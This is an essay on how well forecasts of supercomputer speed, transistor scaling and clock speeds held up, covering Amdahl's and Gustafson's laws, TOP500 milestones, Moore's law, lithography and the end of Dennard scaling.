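In December 1985 Alan Karp, a scientist at IBM, offered $100 to the first person to show a speed-up of at least 200 on a general-purpose parallel computer doing scientific work. The offer ran until the end of 1995. He had been to a conference where people talked about machines with a thousand to a million processors, although nobody had shown reasonable results on much smaller ones. *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize* (Bell, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), which Karp co-wrote, reports that he told a reporter he was offering the prize because he didn't think anyone could do it, and that it was only $100 because somebody might.

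By Amdahl's formula, a program can run 200 times faster only if less than 0.5% of its work is sequential, however many processors it uses. On 1,024 processors, the limit is about 0.4%. Gordon Bell liked the challenge but doubted that anyone would meet it. He added an annual prize of $1,000 for the best speed-up of a real application.

The first contest, in 1987, settled the bet eight years before its deadline. Many of the seven entries reported speed-ups between 2.5 and 16. A team from Yale, Bell Labs and Caltech achieved speed-ups of 40 on one program and 100 on another. Robert Benner, John Gustafson and Gary Montry of Sandia National Laboratories, whose group had been about to lose its funding, won both prizes with speed-ups of 400 to 600 on three applications. They used an nCUBE, a machine with 1,024 processors, each with its own small memory.

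The Sandia team's results fit Amdahl's law, although people sometimes say they broke it. A speed-up of 400 on 1,024 processors corresponds to a sequential share of 0.15%, and 600 corresponds to 0.07%. The sceptics used the right formula but didn't realise how small the sequential share of a real program could be. Minsky's conjecture was too low by a factor of 40 to 60. Three programs from one laboratory are weak evidence about the average program, and the other entries suggest that results like these were rare.

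### Gustafson's reply

The Sandia team also questioned the assumption that the problem stays the same size. People with bigger computers usually run bigger problems, for instance by simulating the same object on a finer grid. Gustafson set out this argument in 1988.

Suppose a program needs 100 minutes on one processor, including one minute for sequential work such as reading the input. On 1,024 processors it takes about 1.1 minutes, a speed-up of 91. If the user makes the grid a thousand times larger, the parallel work grows to 99,000 minutes while the sequential work still takes one minute. The parallel machine then finishes in about 98 minutes. One processor would need almost 69 days, so the speed-up is over 1,000.

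Gustafson's law expresses this by measuring the sequential share on the parallel machine. If *s*′ is the share of the parallel running time that goes to sequential work, then:

**scaled speed-up = *s*′ + (1 − *s*′) × *N***

With *s*′ at 1% and 1,024 processors, the speed-up is 1,014. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer if we put in the larger problem's sequential share on a single processor, about 0.001%. The two laws agree but hold different quantities fixed. The Sandia team calculated that their programs would reach speed-ups of nearly 1,000 if the problems grew with the machine.

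The reply applies to a weather forecaster who wants more detail, but not to someone who wants today's calculation to finish sooner. It fails if the sequential work grows along with the problem. It also requires each processor to have enough memory for its part of the larger problem.

### The microprocessors take over

Sandia's nCUBE had 1,024 processors, but each ran at only about 0.35 megaflops. Together they could reach about 360 megaflops, less than half the peak of a four-processor Cray X-MP. Massively parallel machines needed much faster processors to win on speed as well.

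The microprocessor industry solved this problem. CMOS transistors were small and used little power, so engineers could fit a whole processor on one chip. This shortened the wires, made cooling easier, and made the processor cheap to produce in large numbers. In 1983 researchers at Caltech connected 64 small computers, each with a 5-megahertz Intel processor, into a machine called the Cosmic Cube. According to Bell, it provided about 50 times as much computing per dollar as the Cray-1. It inspired the founders of nCUBE, and Intel began selling a similar line of machines in 1985.

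Kissell writes in *The Dead Supercomputer Society* (1998) that high-end personal computers by then had processors with faster clocks than Cray Research's top machine of 1994. If that machine was the T90, which ran at 450 megahertz, microprocessor clock speeds had risen at least 90-fold in 15 years. Those of Cray's vector machines had risen less than sixfold in 19 years. Kissell attributes most of the microprocessors' gains in the decade before 1998 to faster clocks and more hardware on the chip, and less to clever design, much of which relied on techniques that supercomputer designers had used first.

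The remaining cause was cost. The National Research Council explains that mass production made the price of ordinary microprocessors fall much faster than that of custom ones. Once a program could use many processors, a machine full of cheap ones was bound to become the better buy eventually. DARPA helped by moving its funding towards machines with commercial processors from the late 1980s. In 1989 Eugene Brooks called the shift to microprocessors the "attack of the killer micros".

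Bell counts nearly 50 supercomputer companies that started and failed during the transition, many of them with designs that turned out to have no market. One startup, Thinking Machines, did take the speed record, in 1993. The peak speed of its CM-5 works out to 128 megaflops for each of the 1,024 microprocessors, about a seventh of the speed of a C90 processor. Each microprocessor also had an added vector unit, so the CM-5 still relied partly on Cray's approach of vector processing.

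Vector processors regained the record later in 1993, when Fujitsu connected 140 of them, each with its own memory, and reached twice the CM-5's Linpack speed. Japanese machines of that kind held the record for most of the time until June 1997, when Intel's ASCI Red took it with more than 7,000 microprocessors. Machines with a single shared memory therefore lost the lead in 1993, about four years before machines with vector processors did.

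### Who expected it

FCCSET's officials wanted research on machines with hundreds or thousands of processors so that the designs would be ready for the 1990s, when those machines took the lead. But they assumed the chips would need special government support. They blamed personal computers for chipmakers' neglect of supercomputers, and did not foresee that the personal computer market would supply the processors.

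*Computing at the speed limit*, a 1982 magazine article, was more accurate about chips. It predicted that very large-scale integration, which puts a great many transistors on one chip, would lead to affordable machines with sustained speeds of billions of operations per second. Such machines did arrive, although Cray's ECL computers passed a gigaflops on Linpack first.

Worlton's record is mixed, but better than it may look. He was wrong about Josephson junctions but right that the 1980s could bring a gain of one to two orders of magnitude, and that much of it would have to come from parallel processing. His advice to prefer a few fast processors also held until 1993, long enough to be useful to a buyer who needed a machine in 1982.

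Bell and colleagues write that by 1986 it was clear the future lay in parallel machines with separate memories. This was probably less obvious at the time than it seems in hindsight. Karp was betting against large speed-ups, Bell himself expected nobody to win, and Cray Research kept developing shared-memory vector machines for another nine years.

### Physics, money or software

Software explains less of the slowdown than Amdahl's law might suggest. Even with a perfect speed-up, the nCUBE of 1987 would have been slower than a Cray, because its individual processors were so slow. Better parallel programs could not have produced a much faster computer from cheap parts until the end of the decade. They would have helped people who already had a four- or eight-processor Cray, and not having them probably delayed the switch to microprocessors by a few years after 1987.

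Physical limits do explain why ECL improved slowly. Its heat and long wires made every increase in clock speed difficult, and the substitutes were hard to build even for IBM, which had far more money than Cray Research. But silicon itself could still improve a great deal. CMOS started out slower than ECL and overtook it within about 15 years.

The slowdown was therefore mainly economic, because paying to develop the faster technology took a much larger market than supercomputing. Supercomputer companies had sold about 70 machines by 1983, too few to fund a new generation of chips. The makers of personal computers funded it instead, and supercomputer builders then bought those chips. They have depended on technology developed for other markets ever since. Looking back at a 1982 report on American supercomputing policy, Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues (2025) warn that market-driven hardware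 design is moving further from what scientific computing needs.

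## Did promised supercomputers arrive on time?

Promised supercomputers usually did not arrive on time. Companies that promised a particular machine tended to deliver it late, deliver part of it, or give up. People who forecast only the year of a milestone did somewhat better. Their dates were two years too early for the teraflop, about six years too late for the petaflop, and two to four years too early for the exaflop.

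| Promise or forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Stretch, 100 times existing speed | 1956 | – | Delivered 1961 | Too slow |
| ILLIAC IV, four quadrants | 1960s | – | One quadrant in 1972, working in 1975 | Three-quarters missing |
| Control Data STAR-100 | – | 1970 | 1974 | 4 years late |
| IBM TF-1, 2,000 times existing speed | 1988 | – | Other machines reached that speed in 1997–2000 | Never a record machine |
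| Tenfold gain from parallelism | 1987 | 1992 | By 1992 | None |
| Hundredfold gain from parallelism | 1987 | 1997 | By 1997 | None |
| Millionfold gain from parallelism | 1987 | 2002 | 2013 | 11 years late |
| First teraflop | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 | 2 years late |
| First petaflop | 1994 | About 2014 | 2008 | 6 years early |
| First exaflop, common target | Before 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years late |
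| First exaflop, later target | 2014 | 2020 | 2022 | 2 years late |
| Aurora at 180 petaflops | – | 2018 | 2023, at nearly 2 exaflops | 5 years late, 11 times faster |
| Aurora at 1 exaflop | – | 2021 | 2023, at nearly 2 exaflops | 2 years late, twice as fast |

### Machines promised by name

In 1956 IBM set out to build Stretch, a $10 million computer that was supposed to run nearly a million operations a second and be more than 100 times as fast as existing computers. The two speed targets are consistent only if existing computers ran about 10,000 operations a second. Bell dates Stretch's delivery to 1961. It was much less than 100 times as fast as the faster machines of the time, such as IBM's own 704.

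An announced date isn't always a sincere forecast. In 1964 Control Data's 6600 was the fastest computer. IBM had nothing to match it, so IBM announced a rival, the System/360 Model 91, which it delivered in 1967. Control Data sued IBM for anti-competitive behaviour, and Bell writes that the premature announcement allowed Control Data to win.

ILLIAC IV was a University of Illinois project led by Daniel Slotnick. The design called for four quadrants, or blocks of processing elements, that would all carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. Burroughs, the contractor, delivered a single quadrant to NASA in 1972, and getting it to work took another three years. By then the Cray-1 was arriving. NASA used ILLIAC IV for a few specialized calculations, including a search for prime numbers, and shut it down in 1982.

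Control Data delivered the first STAR-100 to Livermore in 1974, four years late. Even then, it was slower than the company's older 6600 and 7600 at handling numbers one at a time. While developing the STAR-100, the company was also paying for another large project, Seymour Cray's 8600, a four-processor successor to the 7600. The 8600 reached an impasse in 1972 and never became a product.

IBM's TF-1 was the most ambitious of these machines. In 1988 Time described a design with 33,000 processors, 4,000 miles of internal wiring and a switch 80 feet across. It was supposed to be 2,000 times as fast as the supercomputers of the day. If the comparison was with a four-processor Cray X-MP, the target was 1.6 teraflops, or nearly 50 megaflops per processor. The nCUBE that had just won the first Gordon Bell Prize ran at about 0.35 megaflops per processor.

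TF-1 never appeared among the record machines. Intel's ASCI Red passed 1.6 teraflops of peak speed in 1997. If Time meant the newer Cray Y-MP, the target was 5.3 teraflops, which no machine passed until IBM's ASCI White in 2000.

### Bell's forecasts of 1987

In July 1987 Gordon Bell was running the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation. Microsoft Research's *Supercomputing & The CyberInfrastructure*, a collection of his writings, quotes an interview in which he said the agency wanted computers to become ten times faster within five years and a hundred times faster within the decade, not counting gains from vector processing. Many researchers thought these goals were too low and wanted a millionfold speedup within 15 years.

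Bell's two targets amount to the same growth rate, a doubling every 18 months. The researchers' target required a doubling every nine months.

Thirty years later, Bell (2017), in *Gordon Bell Prize, Three Decades*, judged the forecasts by the machines' processor counts. He credited the tenfold gain to machines such as Intel's Delta, with 512 processors, and the hundredfold gain to ASCI Red, with 9,152. He named Sequoia, with about 1.6 million processors, as the machine that reached the researchers' million, and gave the year as 2013.

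This is a generous way to score the forecasts because, under Amdahl's law, a program's speedup may be far smaller than the number of processors. The forecasts also lack a clear baseline. If the baseline is a single processor, the Sandia team beat the hundredfold target on three programs in the same year that Bell set it.

We can also score the forecasts by the peak speed of the fastest machine, although that includes the vector gains that Bell left out. The Cray-2 had a peak of 1.9 gigaflops in 1987. A Fujitsu machine passed a hundred times that speed in late 1993, about four years before Bell's deadline. Jaguar, at the Oak Ridge laboratory, was the first to pass a million times the Cray-2's peak, in 2009. By this measure, Bell's forecasts still hold up, and the researchers were too optimistic by seven years instead of 11.

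### Whether to wait for the teraflop

In 1989 Bell forecast that someone could build a computer with a peak speed of one teraflop by 1995, if price didn't matter. By 1992 the US government had a large research programme aimed at that speed, and manufacturers were offering to reach it before 1995. Intel offered a machine with about 6,000 nodes, each with a peak speed of 300 megaflops, for a total of 1.8 teraflops. It would cost $300 million and arrive in late 1993.

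Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*, called such a purchase foolish. His main argument was about price. Chips were improving so fast, and so many companies were competing, that a buyer who waited three years could have a teraflop for about $30 million. (Elsewhere in the article he put it at $40 million.)

He also doubted that users would benefit much from the early machines. The Delta reached 14 of its 20 gigaflops when solving 25,000 equations. But he expected machines with several thousand processing elements to run at negligible speed on 1,000 equations, a more typical problem for a supercomputer user. He wanted the government to spend the money on software and training instead.

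The first teraflop machine was ASCI Red, which topped the TOP500 list in June 1997 with a peak of 1.8 teraflops. (Some accounts date the machine to 1996.) The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* gives its cost as $72 million in 2023 dollars, or about $38 million in 1997 dollars. Bell's price was about right, but his date was two years too early. A buyer who turned down Intel's offer and waited until 1997 got the same peak speed for about an eighth of the price.

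However, the cheaper machine, ASCI Red, was part of a government programme and not solely a product of market competition. The Department of Energy set up the programme, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, because it saw no prospective American supplier. Bell later called the programme critical and successful. It isn't clear who would have built the machine if every agency had followed his advice to wait.

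Bell's forecasts about design were worse. He thought it almost certain that mainstream computers after 1995 would have many processors sharing one memory, probably modeled on a machine from Kendall Square Research. Kendall Square failed, and Bell later admitted that clusters of ordinary computers were replacing shared-memory designs. He also expected Cray's type of machine to reach a teraflop in 2000, but the line ended with the T90, which ran at about a sixteenth of that speed.

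He was right about the next milestone, a petaflops machine. In 1992 he wrote that one costing half a billion dollars did not look feasible by 2001. The first one arrived in 2008 and cost about $140 million in 2023 dollars.

### Why the petaflop was early and the exaflop late

In 1994 a workshop of computing specialists in Pasadena judged that a petaflops computer would be feasible in about 20 years. The fastest machine of that year ran Linpack at 124 gigaflops, so a petaflop was 13 doublings away. Reaching it in 20 years would require speed to double about every 18 months, a common estimate of how fast chips were improving.

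Supercomputers improved faster than individual processors because their builders also kept adding processors. By the early 2000s, extrapolating from the TOP500 list suggested that a supercomputer would reach a petaflop near the end of the decade. IBM's Roadrunner did so in June 2008, after supercomputer speed had been doubling about every 13 months.

The exaflop forecasts assumed that this faster growth would continue. If speed doubles every year, a thousandfold gain takes ten years, and ten years after Roadrunner is 2018. insideHPC's *Benchmarks Schmenchmarks Big Iron Data and the November 2015 TOP500* (2015) reports that 2018 was the target for exascale until a few years earlier. According to Bell's 2017 talk, the American company SGI and China's National University of Defense Technology, which built the 2013 record holder Tianhe-2, had each planned an exaflops machine for 2018. His 2014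 history of supercomputing gives 2018 in one place and 2020 in another.

None of these dates was met. The first exaflops machine on the TOP500 list was Frontier, at Oak Ridge, in 2022. The first Chinese one on the list was LineShine, from a different group, in 2026. TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners submit results, so a Chinese machine may have reached that speed earlier.

Below, we compare what went into each thousandfold gain, using Roadrunner's speed by the end of 2008, 1.105 petaflops, and Tom's Hardware's figures for Frontier's current speed and power. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) puts the price of each of the first three American exascale machines at roughly $600 million.

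| | ASCI Red to Roadrunner, 1997–2008 | Roadrunner to Frontier, 2008–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed | ×830 | ×1,220 |
| Power use | ×2.9 | ×9.9 |
| Speed per watt | ×280 (67% a year) | ×120 (41% a year) |
| Price of the machine | ×1.9 | ×4.3 |
| Speed per dollar | ×430 (73% a year) | ×290 (50% a year) |

From 2008 to 2022, efficiency improved more slowly, and buyers partly compensated with bigger machines that cost more and used more power. At Roadrunner's efficiency, an exaflop machine would have needed over two gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. If prices had not risen, then at 50% improvement a year the exaflop machine would have arrived three or four years later still.

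The extra power also hid the problem for a while. Tianhe-2 reached 34 petaflops in 2013, about 31 times Roadrunner's speed five years earlier, which kept record speed almost exactly on course for an exaflop in 2018. But Tianhe-2 drew 18 megawatts, seven times as much power as Roadrunner, and speed per watt had risen only about fourfold. Few owners could afford another sevenfold increase in power. Over the next nine years, record speed grew 40-fold, or 51% a year, while power use rose by only about 40%.

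Efficiency improved more slowly because Dennard scaling had ended around 2005 to 2007, so smaller transistors no longer allowed faster clocks without extra power. A forecaster in 2008 could have known this, but the record speed kept doubling every year until 2013, so anyone who looked only at record speeds had little reason to doubt the 2018 date.

Aurora, at the Argonne laboratory, had its own delays on top of the general slowdown. The original plan was for a 180-petaflops machine in 2018, and the next was for a one-exaflop machine in 2021. Intel delivered it in 2023 with a peak of almost two exaflops and wrote off $300 million of a $500 million contract. IBM withdrew from Blue Waters, a supercomputer for the University of Illinois, because it would have cost $1.5 billion, and Cray built a different machine under the same name for $188 million.

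Other machines were faster than planned. The Next Platform reports that Frontier was slightly faster than its 2019 design and that El Capitan, at Livermore, was 1.9 times as fast as planned, although the Department of Energy spent about 20% more on the two.

### The slowdown across the TOP500

Growth in supercomputer speed slowed first at the bottom of the TOP500 list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) reports that the speed of the 500th machine grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008, and HPCwire (2015) reports 55% a year after that. The doubling time therefore rose from 13 months to 19. The combined speed of all 500 machines kept growing at its old rate until June 2013, then slowed too.

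Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's authors, explained the five-year gap in a talk reported by The Next Platform (2019). Most machines near the bottom of the list belong to companies, which compare price with performance. When new processors stopped getting much faster, these companies bought smaller systems or put off buying. Government laboratories have steady budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and then buy a bigger machine. This kept the total growing, since the largest machines make up most of it, but the laboratories couldn't keep waiting longer between purchases.

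Strohmaier's explanation fits the slowdown better than the recession that began in 2007, which some people had blamed, because growth didn't recover when the economy did. The Next Platform adds that many large centres were switching to graphics chips and similar processors in those years, which gave a one-time increase in speed. Its article *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggests that the exascale target also slowed purchases, because users held on to their budgets while they waited for the new technology.

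The average age of systems on the list also doubled, from 7.6 months in the list's early years to more than 15 months between 2008 and 2013.

*top500 accidential benchmarking* (2021), a set of slides on the list's history, gives the time for a thousandfold gain as 11 years, then 15, then 20, or growth of 87%, 58% and 41% a year. Growth since then has been close to the lowest of these rates. The list's total rose from 2.43 exaflops in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020) to 19.57 exaflops in November 2026, or 42% a year.

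*Green HPC* (2024) also finds a clear break in the second half of 2013, but its average doubling time of 1.87 years looks too long. Total speed grew from 1.17 teraflops on the first list, in 1993, to 2.8 exaflops in 2021, which is a doubling about every 1.3 years.

Progress has slowed much more at the bottom of the list than at the top. The 500th machine ran at 1.32 petaflops in November 2020 and 2.857 petaflops six years later, a rise of only 14% a year. Extrapolating the 55% rate from 2020 would have given about 18 petaflops by now, more than six times the actual speed.

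LineShine still led the TOP500 list in November 2026, at 2.198 exaflops, and the top ten had not changed since June (TOP500, 2026). Only 27 machines on the list were new, the fewest ever, compared with about 160 every six months in the early 2000s. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the drop to AI companies buying up chips and memory, not to slower technical progress. That may well explain the latest figures, but the breaks of 2008 and 2013 came long before the AI boom.

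### The zettaflop

The next milestone is a zettaflop, or 1,000 exaflops. *Finally, how many efficiencies supercomputers have?* (2020) criticizes researchers who had noticed the slowdown of 2013 but still extrapolated the old trend and expected zettascale computing in little more than a decade, which would be the early 2030s. LineShine is almost nine doublings short of a zettaflop, so record speed would now have to double every seven or eight months to reach it by 2032.

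The paper's own outlook for the exaflop was too pessimistic. It stated that there was "no sign of life" from Frontier or Aurora, but Frontier passed an exaflop soon afterwards.

The arrival formula gives very different dates depending on the growth rate:

| Growth rate continued from LineShine | Doubling time | First zettaflop |
|---|---|---|
| 90% a year, the 500th machine's rate from 1994 to 2008 | 1.1 years | 2036 |
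| 42% a year, the TOP500 total since 2020 | 2.0 years | 2044 |
| 34% a year, the record speed since June 2021 | 2.3 years | 2047 |

The later dates look more plausible because of the power a zettaflop machine would need. Germany's Jupiter Booster, the most efficient exascale machine, delivers one exaflop for 15.8 megawatts, so a zettaflop at that efficiency would need almost 16 gigawatts. To run on 40 megawatts, about what LineShine uses, a zettaflop machine would have to be 400 times as efficient as Jupiter. If speed per watt keeps rising by 41% a year, as it did between Roadrunner and Frontier, that will take until about 2044.

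Even that may be optimistic, because Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, has stopped making its chips faster at the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack requires. AI programs can use shorter, less precise numbers. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, by Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, compares three generations of Nvidia chips. Between 2022 and 2026, peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose from 989 to 4,000 teraflops. On 64-bit numbers, it fell from 67 to 33 teraflops in the units built for matrix arithmetic and stayed at about 33 in the ordinary units.

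Reaching a peak speed of one zettaflops would take 30 million of the newest chips calculating with 64-bit numbers, but only 250,000 with 16-bit numbers. The AI company xAI had more than 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus system in 2025, although they were older and about a quarter as fast. Someone may therefore announce a zettaflops computer many years before one appears on the TOP500. A forecast that doesn't specify the precision could then be judged either correct or badly wrong.

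The machines now on order are far from a zettaflop on Linpack. Oak Ridge expects Discovery in 2028, with three to five times Frontier's speed, or about four to seven exaflops. A zettaflop is roughly 150 to 250 times that speed. Discovery's price is uncertain. The Next Platform has seen a figure of $500 million but guesses $4 billion. If the guess is right, a teraflop of 64-bit speed will cost more on Discovery than it did on Frontier. Japan plans to have a successor to Fugaku running in about 2030, according to Science Japan (2025).

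## Why did chips outlast the predicted limits while clock speeds fell short of the roadmaps?

Chipmakers kept finding ways to print smaller transistors, so most forecasts that chips would soon stop shrinking were too pessimistic. But after about 2004, they could no longer lower a chip's voltage as its transistors shrank. Without lower voltages, faster clocks produced too much heat, and clock speeds fell far short of the forecasts.

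The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chipmakers and their suppliers in five regions drew up together, contains both kinds of forecast. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists its main targets. Between 2001 and 2016, the lines on a memory chip were to narrow from 130 to 22 nanometres, and processor clock speeds were to rise from 1.7 to 28.8 gigahertz. Chips kept shrinking after 2016, but no processor has come close to 28.8 gigahertz.

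### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, tried to work out how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. He reasoned that adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a fault, so beyond some number the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized the cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975.

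According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, Moore drew his trend line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. But he also checked that the result was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. He concluded that reaching the target would take engineering effort but no new science.

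The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years after Moore's forecast, rather than the ten doublings he predicted. His forecast was therefore about a year early, or too high by a factor of two.

By 1975 the most complex chips had about 65,000 times as many components as the first planar transistor of 1959. Moore (1975) split this growth into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, meaning that designers wasted less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring.

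Moore thought the gains from cleverness were nearly over. A new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its components almost as tightly as the lines allowed, leaving room for at most a fourfold improvement. The other two factors together had given a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. He predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by 1980.

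Moore predicted the new growth rate correctly, but he expected the slowdown to come later. CCD memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them (Mollick 2006). Growth slowed almost immediately, and chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

Later measurements were close to his figure of two years. Mollick found that the number of transistors per square millimetre of memory chip doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), a talk by an Intel executive, gives a doubling time of 1.96 years for the number of transistors on Intel's new processor designs since 1971. The popular figure of 18 months has no clear source. It may come from memory chips, whose capacity manufacturers quadrupled every two to three years, partly by making the chips larger.

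### Limits that engineers got past

Many predictions that circuits would stop shrinking were about the limits of lithography, which prints a circuit on silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. Light blurs details much finer than its wavelength, so people expected chipmakers to need another method before long. In 1975, when the finest lines were 5 micrometres wide, Moore expected electron beams or X-rays to provide the extra resolution. He saw no basic problem with the transistors themselves until lines reached one micrometre or less.

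According to Mollick, the industry expected optical lithography to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some companies spent heavily on replacements. But the technique kept improving, and chipmakers were still using it in 2006.

The forecasters had treated the resolution of optical lithography as more or less fixed. Kahng describes two of the techniques that improved it. Engineers distort the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image comes out in the right shape. They also use masks that shift the phase of some of the light, so that waves cancel where the image should be dark. With such masks, manufacturers in 2001 could print 130-nanometre lines using 248-nanometre light.

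The 2001 roadmap nevertheless made a similar mistake. It listed 193-nanometre light as an option for the chips of 2004 but not for any later generation. For 2007 it listed 157-nanometre light and several exotic methods, including extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. For 2010 it listed only the exotic methods.

Chipmakers did not start volume production with EUV until about 2019, 12 years after the first date on the roadmap. *HPC Forecast*, an article on the future of supercomputing written soon after the US passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, still describes the industry as shifting to EUV.

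Until EUV was ready, chipmakers kept using 193-nanometre light. They put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, and printed the densest layers in several passes with different masks. The extra passes added cost but let chipmakers keep shrinking line widths without EUV. The roadmap overestimated how quickly EUV would progress and underestimated what 193-nanometre light could do, but the two errors largely cancelled out in its line-width forecasts.

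The industry's roadmaps also kept predicting slowdowns that did not come. The 1994 edition assumed that line widths would shrink by 30% every three years, but they shrank that much in two. The 1999 edition expected 130-nanometre lines in 2002 and 100-nanometre lines in 2005. Semiconductor Digest reports that 130-nanometre lines arrived in 2001, and that by then the industry expected 100-nanometre lines in 2003. The 2001 edition predicted a return to the three-year pace for memory chips, though Kahng's slide on this forecast notes that the same had been said before.

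| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of complexity rises to two years | 1975 | About 1980 | Slowed almost at once |
| Optical lithography stops being useful | – | Mid-1980s | Still standard in 2006 |
| Lines shrink by 30% every three years | 1994 | – | Every two years |
| 130-nanometre lines | 1999 | 2002 | 2001 |
| Successor to 193-nanometre light | 2001 | 2007 | About 2019 |
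| Transistor density can't keep up its pace | 2011 | 2021–2026 | Slower by about 2022 |

Some people have used a generous standard to claim that predicted limits were accurate. In a later note on Byte's *The Limits of Computing* (1998), the writer says his limits on feature size and clock speed for 2010 were within an order of magnitude of the real figures, and calls this close to a bullseye. But a tenfold error in feature size means a hundredfold error in density, which is about 13 years of progress if density doubles every two years.

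### Dennard's rule

Smaller transistors used to mean faster clocks. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this into a design rule, now known as Dennard scaling. Under this rule, designers reduce the voltage in the same proportion as the transistor's dimensions, so the electric field inside it stays the same.

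The power that a transistor uses for switching depends on three things:

**power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed**

Capacitance is the charge needed to raise the voltage by a given amount. If engineers halve every dimension and follow the rule, the quantities change as follows.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1/2 | The rule requires it |
| Capacitance | 1/2 | A quarter of the area, but insulation half as thick |
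| Current | 1/2 | The transistor is half as wide |
| Switching time | 1/2 | A quarter of the charge to move, with half the current |
| Clock speed | 2 | Switching takes half as long |
| Power per transistor | 1/4 | 1/2 × (1/2)² × 2 |
| Transistors per unit area | 4 | Each takes a quarter of the area |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1/4 × 4 |

If a transistor's dimensions and voltage are both halved, a chip can hold four times as many transistors in the same area and run them twice as fast without getting hotter. If the voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, because its lower capacitance only offsets the faster clock. With four times as many transistors, the chip produces four times as much heat.

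Chipmakers raised clock speeds faster than the rule allowed. Each new generation shrank dimensions to about 0.7 of their previous size, which should have made clocks 1.4 times as fast, but designers doubled the clock speed. Kahng explains that the other factor of 1.4 came from splitting the work into smaller steps, so that the processor did less in each cycle. This could not go on indefinitely, because each step adds some overhead and a clock cycle must be long enough for a minimum amount of logic.

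Chipmakers also got extra speed by lowering the voltage each generation to only 0.85 of its previous level, instead of the 0.7 the rule called for. Power per transistor then stays about the same (0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 1), but the number of transistors per unit area doubles, so heat per unit area doubles too. Heat was therefore already a growing problem while voltages were still falling.

### Why voltages stopped falling

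A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, a transistor needs a lower threshold, but lowering the threshold increases the leakage exponentially.

These figures from the 2001 roadmap's plans for high-performance processors show how quickly leakage becomes unmanageable. Leakage is in microamperes per micrometre of transistor width.

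| | 2001 | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Threshold voltage | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Leakage | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold by 0.14 volts between 2001 and 2007 would have raised leakage a hundredfold, or tenfold for every 0.07 volts. Making the transistor smaller doesn't help, because this sensitivity depends mainly on temperature. These figures are for room temperature. Kahng puts leakage another 15 to 40 times higher in a working chip, at 100 to 125°C.

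By 2007 a square centimetre of chip would also have had about five times as many transistors, each less than half as wide. If they had all been the fast type, the power lost to leakage would have grown more than a hundredfold in six years.

The roadmap acknowledged this. It suggested using the fast, leaky transistors only where a chip needed them and switching off idle parts, and it calculated that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. But it assumed from the start that transistors would keep getting 17% faster every year, as they had in the past. It treated that rate as a requirement, accepted whatever leakage resulted, and in effect left others to deal with the heat.

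No one found a good enough solution to the heat problem. According to the National Research Council, lowering the voltage while raising the clock speed was becoming infeasible by 2004. A chip in a mass-market computer can get rid of a few hundred watts of heat at most, and designers had reached that limit.

### The clock speeds that never came

| Year | 2001 roadmap (GHz) | What manufacturers sold |
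|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 in IBM's Power6, an unusually fast chip |
| 2010 | 11.5 | About 3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | Rarely much above 3.5, with a ceiling of about 5 (as of 2019) |

The Power6 figure comes from the National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011), and the figures in the last row come from The Next Platform. The roadmap projected that clock speeds would pass 10 gigahertz in about 2009. Its projections were too high by a factor of almost four for 2010 and six to eight for 2016.

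Intel's Gelsinger made an even bolder forecast at a conference in February 2001, predicting that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. Intel did sell processors with over a billion transistors by 2010, but ordinary clock speeds were only about a seventh to a tenth of his forecast.

His talk explained well why the forecast would fail. He showed that if transistor counts and clock speeds kept doubling every two years, processors would soon need far too much power for any practical use. He said "business as usual" would not work, but then closed with the forecast of 20 to 30 gigahertz. Reaching those speeds from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 required clocks to double every 26 to 30 months, so the forecast assumed some slowdown, but not nearly enough.

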